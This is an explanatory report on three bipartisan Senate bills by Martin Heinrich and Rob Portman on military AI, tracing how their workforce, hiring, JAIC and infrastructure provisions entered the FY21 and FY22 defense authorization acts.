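# Martin Heinrich's bills on artificial intelligence for the military and national security

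## The two senators, their bills and the annual defense act

In 2020 and 2021, US Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and Rob Portman, a Republican from Ohio, introduced three bills on artificial intelligence (AI) in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The bills are the Artificial Intelligence for the Armed Forces Act of 2020 (the Armed Forces Act), the Artificial Intelligence Capabilities and Transparency (AICT) Act of 2021 and the Artificial Intelligence for the Military (AIM) Act of 2021. They cover how the Pentagon finds and trains people who know AI, who runs its AI work, how that work is funded, and how the government should test its AI systems for effects on people's rights. Congress did not pass any of the three as a separate law, but it wrote parts of each into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defense policy and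 authorizes defense spending.

### The senators and their reasons

Heinrich and Portman founded the Senate Artificial Intelligence Caucus in 2019. A caucus is an informal group of legislators with a shared interest and no formal power over bills. One of the AI caucus's main aims, according to MeriTalk's *Senators Launch Bipartisan AI Caucus*, was to connect members of Congress and their staff with AI experts in companies, universities and the executive branch. Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, has since replaced Portman as co-chair, according to the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *Artificial Intelligence Caucus* page.

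In June 2020, Heinrich and Portman talked mainly about staff. Heinrich wanted the Department of Defense (DOD) to have "the authority they need to hire experts in the field", and Portman spoke of hiring more AI and cyber professionals, as Ripon Advance reported in *Portman proposes bipartisan bill to increase number of military AI, cyber experts*. By May 2021, they were also citing public trust. Heinrich spoke of strengthening the government's AI capabilities "while also increasing the public's trust in this technology" in a release from his office, *Heinrich, Portman Announce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Bills*. Portman called trustworthy, transparent AI and troops who understand new technology "common sense priorities". Press releases are advertising, but the change of tone fits the bills. Of the three, only the AICT Act would have set up accredited testing of government AI for effects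 on civil rights.

All three bills went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's version of the NDAA. In 2020 Heinrich was a member of the committee and the senior Democrat on its Strategic Forces Subcommittee, according to a statement from his office. He left in February 2021 for the Appropriations Committee, which writes the spending laws, so he no longer had a vote on Armed Services by the time the two 2021 bills reached it. His move left New Mexico without a senator on Armed Services for the first time since 2015, according to Weapons Complex Monitor's *Heinrich Joins Senate Appropriations Panel in New Congress* (2021). He kept his seat on the Intelligence Committee, as his office announced in *Heinrich Appointed To Appropriations Committee*.

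### The commission behind the bills

Much of the bills' content came from outside the Senate. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an expert advisory body, through section 1051 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019. Congress asked it to consider how the United States could advance AI and related technology and how the government could make better use of them. The commission published interim recommendations during 2020 and its final report in March 2021.

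The NSCAI could only recommend laws, and Portman said in 2020 that its work was "only half the battle", the other half being legislation. The senators acted quickly on its recommendations. According to Portman's office, the Armed Forces Act took up recommendations that the commission had made in March 2020, three months before the bill. The AICT Act drew on the commission's final report and followed it by less than three months. The AIM Act drew on further NSCAI recommendations about the military's technology workforce.

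### The bills and their formal end

| Bill | Number | Introduced | Lead sponsor | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed Forces Act | S. 3965 | June 16, 2020 | Heinrich | To speed up the use of AI in DOD and strengthen its AI workforce |
| AICT Act | S. 1705 | May 19, 2021 | Heinrich | To set up a coordinated federal initiative to develop, buy and field AI for economic and national security |
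| AIM Act | S. 1776 | May 20, 2021 | Portman | To carry out recommendations on military training in emerging technologies |

Strictly speaking, the AIM Act is Portman's bill. LegiScan's page on the *Artificial Intelligence for the Military Act of 2021* lists him first and Heinrich second, although Heinrich's office announced it as a joint effort.

On the day each bill was introduced, the Senate read it twice, a formality, and referred it to the Armed Services Committee, which took no further recorded action. LegiScan's page on the *Artificial Intelligence for the Armed Forces Act of 2020* (2020) lists the bill as "died in committee". ProPublica's record of the *AICT Act of 2021* (2021) ends on the day of introduction. A bill lapses if it has not passed by the end of a two-year Congress, so the Armed Forces Act expired in January 2021 and the other two in January 2023.

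### How a dead bill can still become law

The NDAA is a good place to attach other legislation because Congress reliably passes it. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, reports in its *Defense Primer* (2025) that fiscal year 2025 was the 64th in a row with a defense authorization, and that the year's act ran to 794 pages. A law that long easily has room for short provisions, such as a few paragraphs on hiring programmers.

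The act does not, however, provide any money. An authorization of appropriations legally permits spending up to a certain sum, but an agency can't spend any of it until Congress passes a separate appropriations law. That law doesn't have to match the authorized amounts, though Towell (2021), in *FY2021 National Defense Authorization Act*, described them as historically a reliable indicator of what Congress is inclined to fund. The legal blog Inside Global Tech mixed up the two steps when it wrote that Congress had "appropriated" $400 million to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, in the act for fiscal year 2021 (the FY21 NDAA), which only authorized the money.

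A provision can enter the act at several points, starting with committee markup. Early in the year, each chamber's Armed Services Committee holds hearings on the president's budget request. Its subcommittees then draft their portions of a bill, and the full committee debates and votes on amendments. The Senate committee does most of this in closed session, and it typically reports an "original bill", a text that no senator has introduced before. A senator can therefore offer the wording of a pending bill as an amendment, and the committee can adopt it without voting on the bill itself. Heinrich used this route a year before the Armed Forces Act. The committee adopted his amendment incorporating the Armed Forces Digital Advantage Act, a bill on military careers in computer science, according to the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *Highlights FY20 National Defense Authorization Act*.

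The committee approved its version of the FY21 NDAA on June 10, 2020, six days before Heinrich introduced the Armed Forces Act, according to the *Legislative Roundup* from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The bill therefore came too late to be added in committee. Either its provisions entered the defense act at a later stage, or the committee had already adopted similar language. The second is quite possible, since Heinrich sat on the committee and the NSCAI's recommendations had been public since March.

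The next chance to amend the bill comes on the floor, where the whole chamber considers the committee's version. In the House, a special rule sets which amendments members may offer, and there are sometimes hundreds, many of them grouped together. The Senate relies on agreements that need every senator's consent, and has sometimes considered more than 100 amendments. Filing an amendment does not guarantee its adoption. Heinrich's office announced in *Heinrich Files Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as Amendment to Defense Bill* that he had filed the full text of another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, as an amendment to the defense act for fiscal year 2020. That measure became law only a year later, in modified form.

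In July 2020 the House passed its version of the FY21 NDAA by 295 votes to 125, and the Senate passed its own by 86 to 14. The Constitution requires both chambers to approve exactly the same text, so they had to negotiate. They traditionally do this in a conference committee, whose members come mainly from the two Armed Services Committees. A provision that only one chamber has adopted can be kept, dropped or reworded in conference. The committee then produces a conference report, which each chamber can accept or reject but not amend. This rule helps a senator with a stalled bill, because nobody can remove an individual provision once it is in the report.

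The House approved the FY21 conference report on December 8, 2020, by 335 to 78, and the Senate followed on December 11 by 84 to 13. President Donald Trump vetoed the act on December 23, objecting, among other things, to a process for renaming military bases that honored Confederate officers and to limits on withdrawing troops from Europe, Africa and South Korea. He had also wanted the act to revise Section 230 of the Communications Act, which concerns internet companies' handling of content. None of the objections Towell lists concerned AI. The House voted to override the veto by 322 to 87 on December 28, and the Senate did so by 81 to 13 on January 1, 2021. Both votes exceeded the required two thirds, and the act became law with its AI provisions.

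The two senators introduced the AICT and AIM Acts in May 2021, two months before the Senate committee's markup. This timing suited the committee route better than in 2020, though Heinrich no longer sat on the committee. The committee approved its bill 23 to 3 on July 21, but the full Senate never passed it. A motion to end debate on a modified version failed 45 to 51, so senators lost the chance to add provisions to a Senate-passed bill.

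There was no formal conference either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2022 NDAA* (2021), leaders of the two Armed Services Committees worked out a common text and released it on December 7 as an amendment to an unrelated bill, S. 1605. The House passed it 363 to 70 the same day, the Senate agreed 88 to 11 on December 15, and President Joe Biden signed it on December 27. Because a small group of committee leaders settled the final wording, it is hard for outsiders to trace how a given sentence got into the FY22 act.

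### What "a version of" a bill can mean

Heinrich's office has claimed credit for much of the AI language in the FY21 and FY22 defense acts. Its summary of the FY21 act, *Senator Heinrich FY21 NDAA Provisions*, lists "versions of four major pieces of legislation". One is the Armed Forces Act, and the office identifies two provisions from it. The office's *Senator Heinrich FY22 NDAA Provisions* lists a "modified version" of the AICT Act and "provisions from" the AIM Act.

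The other three measures that the office credits to the FY21 act are civilian. The Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act set up a national office to coordinate federal AI research. A second measure created a task force to plan shared computing power for AI researchers across the country. The third required the Department of Homeland Security to report on deepfakes, realistic digital forgeries of images, sound or video.

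A defense act said to contain "a version of" a bill may include the bill's own text, or a weaker text that, for instance, makes a duty optional or omits a sum of money. Or it may include a similar idea that House members had also proposed. In that case, the senators' bill is only one of several possible sources, and the negotiators may have used another.

The Initiative Act, which Heinrich and Portman introduced in 2019, is an example of overlap with the House. The House's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020) followed in March 2020. A list of House committee amendments (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020) also includes one by Representative Kendra Horn to establish a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative. Inside Global Tech traces the enacted provisions to both the Senate and House bills.

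The military bills overlap with House proposals too. Within a week of the Armed Forces Act, a House subcommittee approved its own plan to move the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's central AI office, higher up the chain of command. Heinrich's office also credits the AIM Act with a requirement in the FY22 act for federal job categories in software development, software engineering, data science and data management. A House bill that the Oversight and Reform Committee approved in July 2021 named the same four fields, according to MeriTalk's *House Oversight Clears Fed Tech Hiring, AI Oversight Bills*. Federal Times reported that the House bill fulfilled a recommendation of the NSCAI.

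That common origin probably explains many of the resemblances. Any member of Congress could turn the commission's published recommendations into a bill, so a shared idea is weak evidence that one bill led to a given provision. Shared wording is better evidence, and the following sections apply this distinction to each provision.

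## Finding, hiring and training people who know AI

The largest part of the three bills concerned staff. Heinrich and Portman argued that the military has too few people who understand software, data and AI, partly because it overlooks them among recruits and applicants or takes too long to hire them. They argued that Congress could help by changing the hiring rules and ordering the Pentagon to recruit differently.

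The claim of a shortage is well supported. The NSCAI concluded in 2021 that the Pentagon's lack of AI talent was one of the greatest obstacles to making the country ready for AI by 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. But a shortage of skilled people is hard to tell apart from a failure to use them. CSET's *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce* argues that the Pentagon already has AI talent that it fails to identify and use. Similarly, the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, interviewed service members and reported in *Appointing a Department of Defense Chief Digital Engineering Recruitment and Management Officer* that those with digital skills left mainly because their posts gave them no chance to use the skills and because they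 saw no career path. If so, hiring more programmers won't help much unless the military also assigns them to programming work.

### The forerunner of 2019

On May 15, 2019, the senators introduced their first attempt, the Armed Forces Digital Advantage Act (S. 1471), which addressed careers. Heinrich compared digital skills to foreign languages, for which the military already recruits people and offers incentives, according to Defense News' *Senate bill would woo high tech ninjas to military* (2019).

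The U.S. Senate's *Armed Forces Digital Advantage Act* (2019) would have made "digital engineering" a core competency of the armed forces. It would have required each service to set up career tracks in the field, with their own training and promotion policies. A new Chief Digital Engineering Recruitment and Management Officer would have overseen the work until September 30, 2029. The officer's duties would have included building a department-wide system to track digital expertise and reporting to the Secretary of Defense every quarter on the state of the "digital forces".

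Parts of the bill became sections 230 and 231 of the defense act for fiscal year 2020, according to Ripon Advance's *Portman's specialized military workforce priorities included in NDAA*. The wording supports this for section 230, which defines digital engineering in the same words as the bill, as the skills involved in "the creation, processing, transmission, integration, and storage of digital data". The section then adds five examples, such as data science and machine learning, that the bill had listed under career tracks. The officer's title is also the same in both.

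The amendment that the Senate committee adopted required an officer, according to the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich, but the final act made the appointment optional, stating that the Secretary "may appoint" a civilian official. The policy remained mandatory and covered more people than the original bill, which applied only to members of the armed forces. The Senate's version of the defense act had already added civilian staff, as FedScoop reported.

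The Defense Innovation Board urged the Secretary to fill the post immediately, under the shorter name of Digital People Officer. It wanted the officer to start inside the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon team that brings in technologists from private companies, and to move out after a year or two. The board thought the post was needed because each military service runs its own personnel system and nobody had the job of helping them work from a common scheme. The Air Force, for example, might create a full AI career while the Army only attached an AI label to soldiers in existing careers. In 2021 Heinrich and Portman proposed requiring a recruiting officer, which suggests that the earlier, optional post had not satisfied them.

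### Rules for hiring civilians

According to the bill's text on the legislation-tracking site Bill Sponsor, Section 201 of the Armed Forces Act would have given the Secretary a year to develop a certificate course for human resources staff, recruiters and managers who hire software developers, data scientists or AI professionals. A personnel officer who doesn't know what a data scientist does will struggle to pick a good one, so the course would have introduced software development, data management and machine learning. It would also have explained the legal routes for hiring specialists.

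The bill aimed to certify 20 percent of these people in the first year and another 10 percent of the workforce each year after that, until the share reached 80 percent in the seventh year. It authorized $2.5 million for the program, but only for fiscal year 2021, so later Congresses would have had to provide the money for most of the period.

Heinrich's office identifies only two provisions of the Armed Forces Act in the FY21 NDAA, and section 201 is not one of them. Section 246 of the NDAA does provide for training human resources staff to recruit technical workers, but the office does not list it as coming from the bill.

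One of the two provisions that the office does claim concerns direct hiring authority, which is legal permission to hire civilians without the usual competitive federal procedure. The Pentagon already had this authority, and Section 202 of the bill was meant to make managers use it and answer for the results. It would have required the Secretary to issue guidance within 180 days telling hiring staff to use direct hiring as much as practicable. The department would have favored panels of specialists over human resources staff for judging which applicants were best qualified. The panels could review portfolios of applicants' earlier work, and the department could pay bonuses to employees who referred good candidates.

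Section 1751 of the FY21 NDAA repeats most of this almost word for word, as the text in ETO AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title XVII, Section 1751* shows. It is among the clearest cases of shared wording in the three bills, but the statute is weaker. The bill said that the Secretary "shall issue guidance", while the statute requires the Secretary to review existing guidance and issue new guidance "where beneficial". The Secretary could therefore decide that the old guidance was good enough. A report to Congress on hiring times, the use of expert panels and the quality of new hires is due within a year of the new guidance, so if the Secretary issues none, the report has no deadline.

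The other change is that Section 1751 leaves out Section 202's clause on qualification standards. That clause would have let the military departments waive standards that unnecessarily restricted the experts' judgment, as far as existing law allowed. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, sets minimum qualifications for the General Schedule, the system of grades and pay that covers most white-collar federal jobs.

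Section 203 of the bill would have gone further by letting any two-star general or admiral, or a civilian of equal authority, waive the standards for an AI job "notwithstanding any other provision of law". A hiring manager would first have had to consult specialists and find that the applicant was the best qualified. Other agencies, including the Departments of State, Commerce and Homeland Security, could have requested exceptions from the Office of Personnel Management for at most 100 hires. Heinrich's office does not list this section among the enacted provisions either.

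One can reasonably argue for waiving formal requirements because some good programmers have no degree, and against it because common standards make it harder for managers to hire their friends. Section 1751 keeps the standards and is meant to improve how applicants are judged within them, so a panel of experts can't help a gifted applicant who fails a formal requirement, even if the experts would have picked that applicant.

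Section 247 of the FY21 act also required the JAIC, the Defense Digital Service and at least one organization in each military department to try using portfolios to hire for some jobs in AI, data science or software development. Applicants would choose their best work, and the organization would assess it as one part of their application. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Section 247*, the Pentagon had until January 1, 2022, to start the pilot. A report was due within two years of the start, covering the speed of hiring, managers' satisfaction with the people hired, and whether to make the method permanent. The authority for the pilot expired after five years, on January 1, 2026. Because section 247 required a trial and a report, it was more useful for testing the senators' theory than section 1751, which only encouraged the use of portfolios.

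Slow hiring also affects jobs outside AI. The Pentagon employs more than 770,000 civilians, and persistent inefficiencies in managing them have led it to look for new methods, according to Ginsberg's *Modernizing Department of Defense Civilian Human Resources*, published by the RAND research institute. Special guidance for a few technical occupations does not change the rest of that system.

### A test for recruits

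Section 204 of the Armed Forces Act would have given the Secretary a year to add a subtest on computational thinking to the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), the test that the military uses to qualify recruits and place them in jobs. Computational thinking includes skills such as breaking a problem into parts, recognizing patterns and creating algorithms. The military would have used the scores, like those of any other subtest, to assign people to careers and choose them for further training. It might then have found recruits with a talent for programming who had never studied it.

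The Senate's version of the FY21 NDAA called for a "special purpose adjunct" to the ASVAB instead of the original subtest. Heinrich's office describes the enacted provision as "an additional examination". A subtest is part of the battery, while particular services use special purpose tests for their own needs, according to a briefing by the Pentagon's testing center, *Defense Testing & Assessment Center (DTAC)* (2023). Heinrich's office argued that the provision would help find talent because every potential recruit must take the ASVAB. That argument fits the original subtest well, but it fits a separate examination only if the services give it to everyone.

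The military probably doesn't use a computational thinking test. The testing center's 2023 briefing mentions a subtest in development on "complex reasoning", which the center hoped would be fairer to minority applicants because schools don't teach its content directly. Complex reasoning may overlap with computational thinking, but the briefing doesn't connect the two. In January 2025 the Pentagon's advisory committee on testing had special purpose tests on its agenda, but the Federal Register (2025) doesn't name them. *Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB) Stakeholder Focus Group Study* describes the center's plan for a wider review of which tests belong in a future ASVAB. None of these documents mentions a computational thinking test, though none is a full list of the tests in use.

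*It's Time for the Military to Rethink Entrance Examinations* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the ASVAB measures academic skills better than the ability to do a job, and recommends practical tasks. A subtest on algorithms could have the same fault if it rewarded people who had taken computer science at school. The portfolio pilot for civilians came closer to CNAS's recommendation, since a portfolio consists of work the applicant has done.

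A new test would mostly help the military sort recruits it already accepts. Low aptitude alone disqualifies only 1 percent of Americans aged 17 to 24, according to the Defense Testing and Assessment Center.

### A chief digital recruiting officer

Section 4 of the AICT Act, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Capabilities and Transparency Act of 2021* (2021), returned to the idea of putting one person in charge of recruiting. It would have created three chief digital recruiting officers, one each for the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. The officers would have recruited at conferences, career fairs and campuses, and brought students on federal scholarships, who owe the government a period of work, into civilian jobs.

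Congress created only the Defense post, in section 909 of the FY22 NDAA. The bill and the law open with nearly the same instruction, which gives the Secretary of Defense 270 days to name a "chief digital recruiting officer" in the Pentagon's Personnel and Readiness office. Much of the rest of the law, as given in ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 909*, differs from the bill.

| | AICT Act, section 4 | FY22 NDAA, section 909 |
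|---|---|---|
| Agencies | Defense, Energy and the intelligence community | Defense |
| People to recruit | "Digital talent", undefined | Civilian digital talent, defined to include AI, software, data and cybersecurity |
| Place in the Pentagon | Head of a digital recruiting office, working with the JAIC director | Subordinate of the Chief Human Capital Officer |
| Role toward human resources staff | Help them use direct hiring | Help train all of them in the available hiring flexibilities |
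| End date | None | September 30, 2025 |

The statute is stronger than the bill in one respect, because it gives the officer a part in training all of the Pentagon's human resources staff. This is close to the purpose of section 201 of the Armed Forces Act, but the statute does not include that section's course, certificate or yearly targets. The officer must also brief Congress every year on successes and difficulties in recruiting.

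Heinrich's office counts section 909 as part of the AICT Act. But Representatives Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, and Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, had proposed the same post. The House Armed Services Committee adopted their amendment by voice vote, in a package of 11 that carried out NSCAI recommendations, according to an announcement by Langevin that Vote Smart republished. Langevin chaired the subcommittee responsible for cyber and innovative technologies, and the two had worked to create the NSCAI in 2018. The matching language shows that section 909 and the senators' bill share a common draft, but not which chamber it came from. The House amendment is at least as likely to be the source as the senators' bill.

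The Secretary had until September 23, 2022 to name the officer. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon appointed Brynt Parmeter as its first chief talent management officer, in the same Personnel and Readiness office. Parmeter's duties included remote work, ways of tracking talent and moving people between government and other organizations. The job overlaps with digital recruiting but is broader and has a different title, so the appointment doesn't show that the Pentagon carried out section 909.

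Unless Congress extended it, the requirement that the Pentagon have a digital recruiting officer expired on September 30, 2025, about three years after the deadline for filling the post. The expiration date applies to the officer's appointment and duties but not to the annual briefing, which is in a separate subsection, so the law, read literally, still requires the officer to give it.

The Pentagon continues to recruit digital talent by other means. The CDAO, the office that absorbed the JAIC, works with universities and companies to find future staff and starts as early as middle school, according to CDAO's *DoW Digital Workforce*. ("DoW" stands for Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

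### Courses for leaders and new job categories

The AIM Act dealt with military training in new technologies, and Heinrich's office lists two of its provisions in the FY22 NDAA. One of them, section 228, required the Pentagon to offer generals, admirals and senior civilian executives courses on emerging technologies and their military and business uses. People who approve budgets and plan operations need some idea of what AI can do. The Pentagon had two years to start the courses and five years to make them compulsory for all of these leaders, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* (2022). The five-year deadline is December 27, 2026.

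The CDAO now offers executives courses on data management, AI adoption and running organizations that use AI. These courses cover much of the material that section 228 describes. Making such a course mandatory for every general and admiral is the harder part of the requirement to meet.

The AIM Act also proposed training for junior officers. Heinrich's office does not list it among the provisions that reached the FY22 act, and section 228 covers only senior leaders. The office had good reason to claim every provision it could, so the junior training was probably dropped before the final text. The loss matters because junior officers work more closely with software day to day, and some of them will be generals in twenty years.

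The second provision, section 1118, gave the Office of Personnel Management 270 days to "establish or update one or more occupational series" (federal job categories) for four fields of software and data work. Without a suitable category, an agency may have to advertise for a data scientist under another name. AI is not among the four fields, and the wording let the office comply by updating a single existing category.

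Heinrich's office said that the new categories would ensure that only "properly trained and highly qualified personnel" held certain demanding jobs. Creating categories can't ensure this by itself, because someone still has to judge the applicants. The claim also seems at odds with the Armed Forces Act, which treated formal qualification standards as an obstacle that generals should be able to waive. The two ideas are compatible only if the new categories come with standards that fit the work.

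### Who counts as AI staff

Job categories also matter because, as a December 2023 GAO review found, the Pentagon couldn't fully identify the people in its AI workforce or the posts that need AI skills. The department had described the kinds of AI work that people do and picked out some relevant occupations, such as computer scientist. But it had not made anyone responsible for entering these roles in its personnel databases, setting up a qualification program or updating its guidance, and it had no timetable for doing so.

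The argument for the bills is hard to test because, without a count of the Pentagon's AI workers, nobody can say with confidence how large the shortage is or whether direct hiring has reduced it. As a cheap first step, CSET suggested that the department reuse outdated function codes to mark AI work. Every Pentagon post already carried one of these two-digit codes. The 2019 bill also gave its proposed officer the job of tracking digital expertise across the department.

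GAO recommended that the Pentagon assign responsibility for the count, set a timetable and make its staffing plans consistent with its wider strategy. The Pentagon partly agreed. In August 2024 it promised to code the AI roles by September 2026 and to finish assigning responsibility by the end of March 2027. But it said it needed more money to carry out the timetable in full.

The Pentagon has made some progress on hiring. Its staffing plan for fiscal years 2024 and 2025 included pilots for recruiting AI talent, with shorter hiring times as one measure of success. GAO accepted this as partial compliance with its recommendation on plans, but noted that the department still used overlapping labels, such as "innovation workforce" and "digital talent", for groups that include AI staff. As of September 2025, when section 909 was due to expire, the Pentagon had sent GAO no further information,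 and the recommendations on responsibility and a timetable remained open.

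## Who runs military AI, and with what money and infrastructure

The Armed Forces Act and the AICT Act also dealt with adoption, which means moving AI from prototype into regular military use, because a military that hires good programmers can still fail to use what they build. Adoption requires someone with the authority to get the Army, Navy and Air Force to cooperate, money to develop promising prototypes further, and shared technical infrastructure so that each unit doesn't have to build its own.

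In its early 2020 recommendations, the NSCAI blamed unclear authority, insufficient infrastructure and a cumbersome buying system for the slow spread of AI through the Pentagon.

### The JAIC and its place in the Pentagon

The Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) by memo in June 2018. The center was meant to coordinate AI projects costing more than $15 million a year and to run large projects itself, such as disaster relief and predicting equipment failures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Section 238 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019 gave this work a basis in law by requiring the department to "develop, mature, and transition" AI into operational use.

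The JAIC's director reported to the chief information officer, who runs the Defense Department's information technology and reports to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking official. The JAIC was only one step lower than its supporters wanted, but it depended on data and cooperation from military services that had no obligation to please the chief information officer. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want Joint AI Center directly under deputy secretary of Defense* reported that House members who wanted to move the center up cited access to data as a reason.

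The NSCAI argued that direct attention from senior leaders would help the JAIC win the services' support. It cited the Strategic Capabilities Office, another Pentagon innovation office, which gained visibility and resources while it reported to the Deputy Secretary. After the department changed that arrangement, Congress restored it in the FY20 NDAA.

Section 101 of the Armed Forces Act followed this advice. The Secretary of Defense would have exercised "authority and direction" over the JAIC and could not have delegated this power below the Deputy Secretary. The center's director would have reported directly to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary on AI policy, priorities, practices and resources.

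Section 102 would have given any officer serving as director the three-star rank of lieutenant general or vice admiral. The JAIC already had a three-star director, but he planned to retire in summer 2020 and the Pentagon was considering a civilian successor. The commission preferred another three-star officer with operational experience, who could deal with the services at a senior level and explain what AI could do for them, but it wanted to keep the option of appointing a civilian later. The bill didn't mention operational experience. It arguably left room for a civilian, because it set a rank only for "an officer appointed to serve as Director".

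### What Congress enacted for the JAIC

Section 232 of U.S. Congress' *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021) raised the position of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) within the Defense Department, but on different terms than the bill proposed.

| | Armed Forces Act, sections 101 and 102 | FY21 NDAA, section 232 |
|---|---|---|
| Director reports to | Secretary or Deputy Secretary | Deputy Secretary |
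| Duration | No limit | Two years, with a possible continuation |
| Rank of a military director | Three stars | Not set |
| Offices that replace the JAIC | Not mentioned | Covered |

The rank requirement apparently did not become law. It is missing from the act's subtitle on AI and from the separate section on the JAIC's buying authority, and Heinrich's office does not claim credit for it.

The reporting line almost certainly came from the House. A draft in the Subcommittee on Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities' *H R 6395—FY21 National Defense Authorization Bill* already had the director reporting to the Deputy Secretary, with no time limit. The draft is dated April 29, 2020, seven weeks before Heinrich and Portman introduced their bill. The Senate's version of the defense act left the JAIC under the chief information officer and encouraged further study, according to CSET,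 so the senators' own chamber had not adopted their proposal. Heinrich's office doesn't credit the reporting line to the Armed Forces Act either.

Section 232 also gave the Secretary 180 days to issue regulations that would let the JAIC's director find, use and share data and AI models from across the department. This may have been more useful day to day than the reporting line, since even a center that reports to a powerful official can't train models without access to data.

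Section 233 created a board of advisors from universities and companies to advise on strategy, ethics, staff and hardware. The board had to meet at least once a quarter and report to Congress each year through September 2024. The House subcommittee had proposed a stronger, standing board of directors over the JAIC, with both senior Pentagon officials and outsiders as members. The Armed Forces Act did not include either board.

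Congress also let the JAIC buy AI. The center previously had no acquisition authority of its own, C4ISRNET (2020) reported. Section 808, *Acquisition Authority of the Director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* (U.S. Congress), required the Secretary of Defense to delegate that authority to the director and provide at least 10 full-time employees from the department's existing staff to support its use.

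The center could spend at most $75 million on new contracts in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2025. This limit applied to money the JAIC already had and added nothing to its budget. Before using the authority, the Pentagon had to send Congress a plan and wait 30 days, and by March 15, 2022, it had to demonstrate something useful that the authority had produced. The power to sign new contracts was set to expire on October 1, 2025, unless Congress extended it. According to the negotiators' explanation, the provision came from the House bill, and the Senate had no similar provision.

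### The prototyping fund

Section 5 of the AICT Act, in the U.S. Senate text, would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Development and Prototyping Fund to help military services pay for the step after a successful prototype. A service may like a new AI tool but have no room for it in a budget it drew up before the tool existed. The bill would have authorized $50 million for the fund, which Congress would still have had to appropriate.

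The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center would have run the fund for the Secretary of Defense, consulting the military services, the Joint Staff and the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. It could have transferred money into a service's own account for a chosen project. Priority would have gone to tools for the combatant commanders, who lead operations in a region or a field such as cyber and often need forces from several services.

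The Secretary would have had to tell the congressional defense committees the amount and purpose of every transfer, along with the project's total expected cost and the estimated cost of finishing it. Congress would have seen from the cost figures when a small transfer was the first payment on an expensive program. But the bill set no deadline for the notices, so the committees might have learned of a transfer only after the service had spent the money.

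The fund would have closed two years after the bill became law, even if Congress was slow to appropriate the money. Two years is a short trial for software that has to go through development, testing and a military service's budget process. The stated purpose was to assess whether such a fund was feasible and advisable, but the bill didn't require a final report on whether the fund had worked.

The FY22 NDAA seems to have left the fund out, since Stanford HAI's summary of the act's AI provisions doesn't include one. The closest provisions were section 227, which changed a JAIC program so that other parts of the Pentagon could contract more easily with AI companies, and section 833, which set up a pilot for new ways of buying emerging technology. As Stanford HAI describes them, neither gave the JAIC money to pass on to the services.

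### A plan for shared infrastructure

Section 6 of the AICT Act had more success. It would have given the Secretary a year to plan a "modern digital ecosystem" in which the military could develop, test, deploy and continually update AI, from headquarters to troops in the field. The plan would have included a common technical design for software, hardware and data, and rules for implementing it across the department. It would also have reviewed "authorities to operate", the security approvals required before software can run on a military network, which can delay a finished program if they are slow.

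Section 1531 of the FY22 NDAA requires a similar plan, called a "digital development infrastructure plan". According to Stanford HAI's summary, the provision calls for "state-of-the-art tools and modern processes", a phrase that also appears in the bill. The shared wording suggests a common source, possibly the NSCAI's final report.

The law was stricter than the bill about who would do the work and when. It gave the Pentagon 60 days, until February 25, 2022, to form a working group from at least 10 of its offices, including the JAIC. The group had to consult outside experts and report to Congress by June 25, 2022. The bill had allowed about twice as long for the plan and didn't require the Secretary to send it to Congress.

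It is unclear whether the group delivered its plan. The Congressional Research Service's 2025 account of the Pentagon's AI organization doesn't mention it. A Pentagon memo of February 1, 2022, gave the JAIC's successor the job of creating "enabling digital infrastructure", so an office was already responsible for this work before the working group was due to form. The successor now supports two large shared systems, the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Both could exist without the plan that section 1531 ordered, so they don't show whether the group delivered it.

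### From the JAIC to the Super Intelligence Office

The Pentagon decided to replace the JAIC while Congress was still writing it into law. On December 8, 2021, a day after the final text of the FY22 act came out, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the CDAO. The new office, which reported directly to Hicks, absorbed the JAIC in 2022 and also took over supervision of the Defense Digital Service. According to the Congressional Research Service, Hicks's memo cited section 238 "as amended", which includes the change section 232 had made.

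The two-year period in section 232 ended on January 1, 2023. After that, the law required the direct reporting line only if the Deputy Secretary had decided at least 30 days earlier to continue it and had notified the defense committees. In practice, the CDAO kept reporting to the Deputy Secretary until August 14, 2025.

On that day a memo from Hicks's successor, Steve Feinberg, placed the CDAO under the "authority, direction, and control" of the Office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon's AI enterprise*. The memo also began three major reviews of the military's AI work, to run for 60 to 120 days, Breaking Defense (2025) reported.

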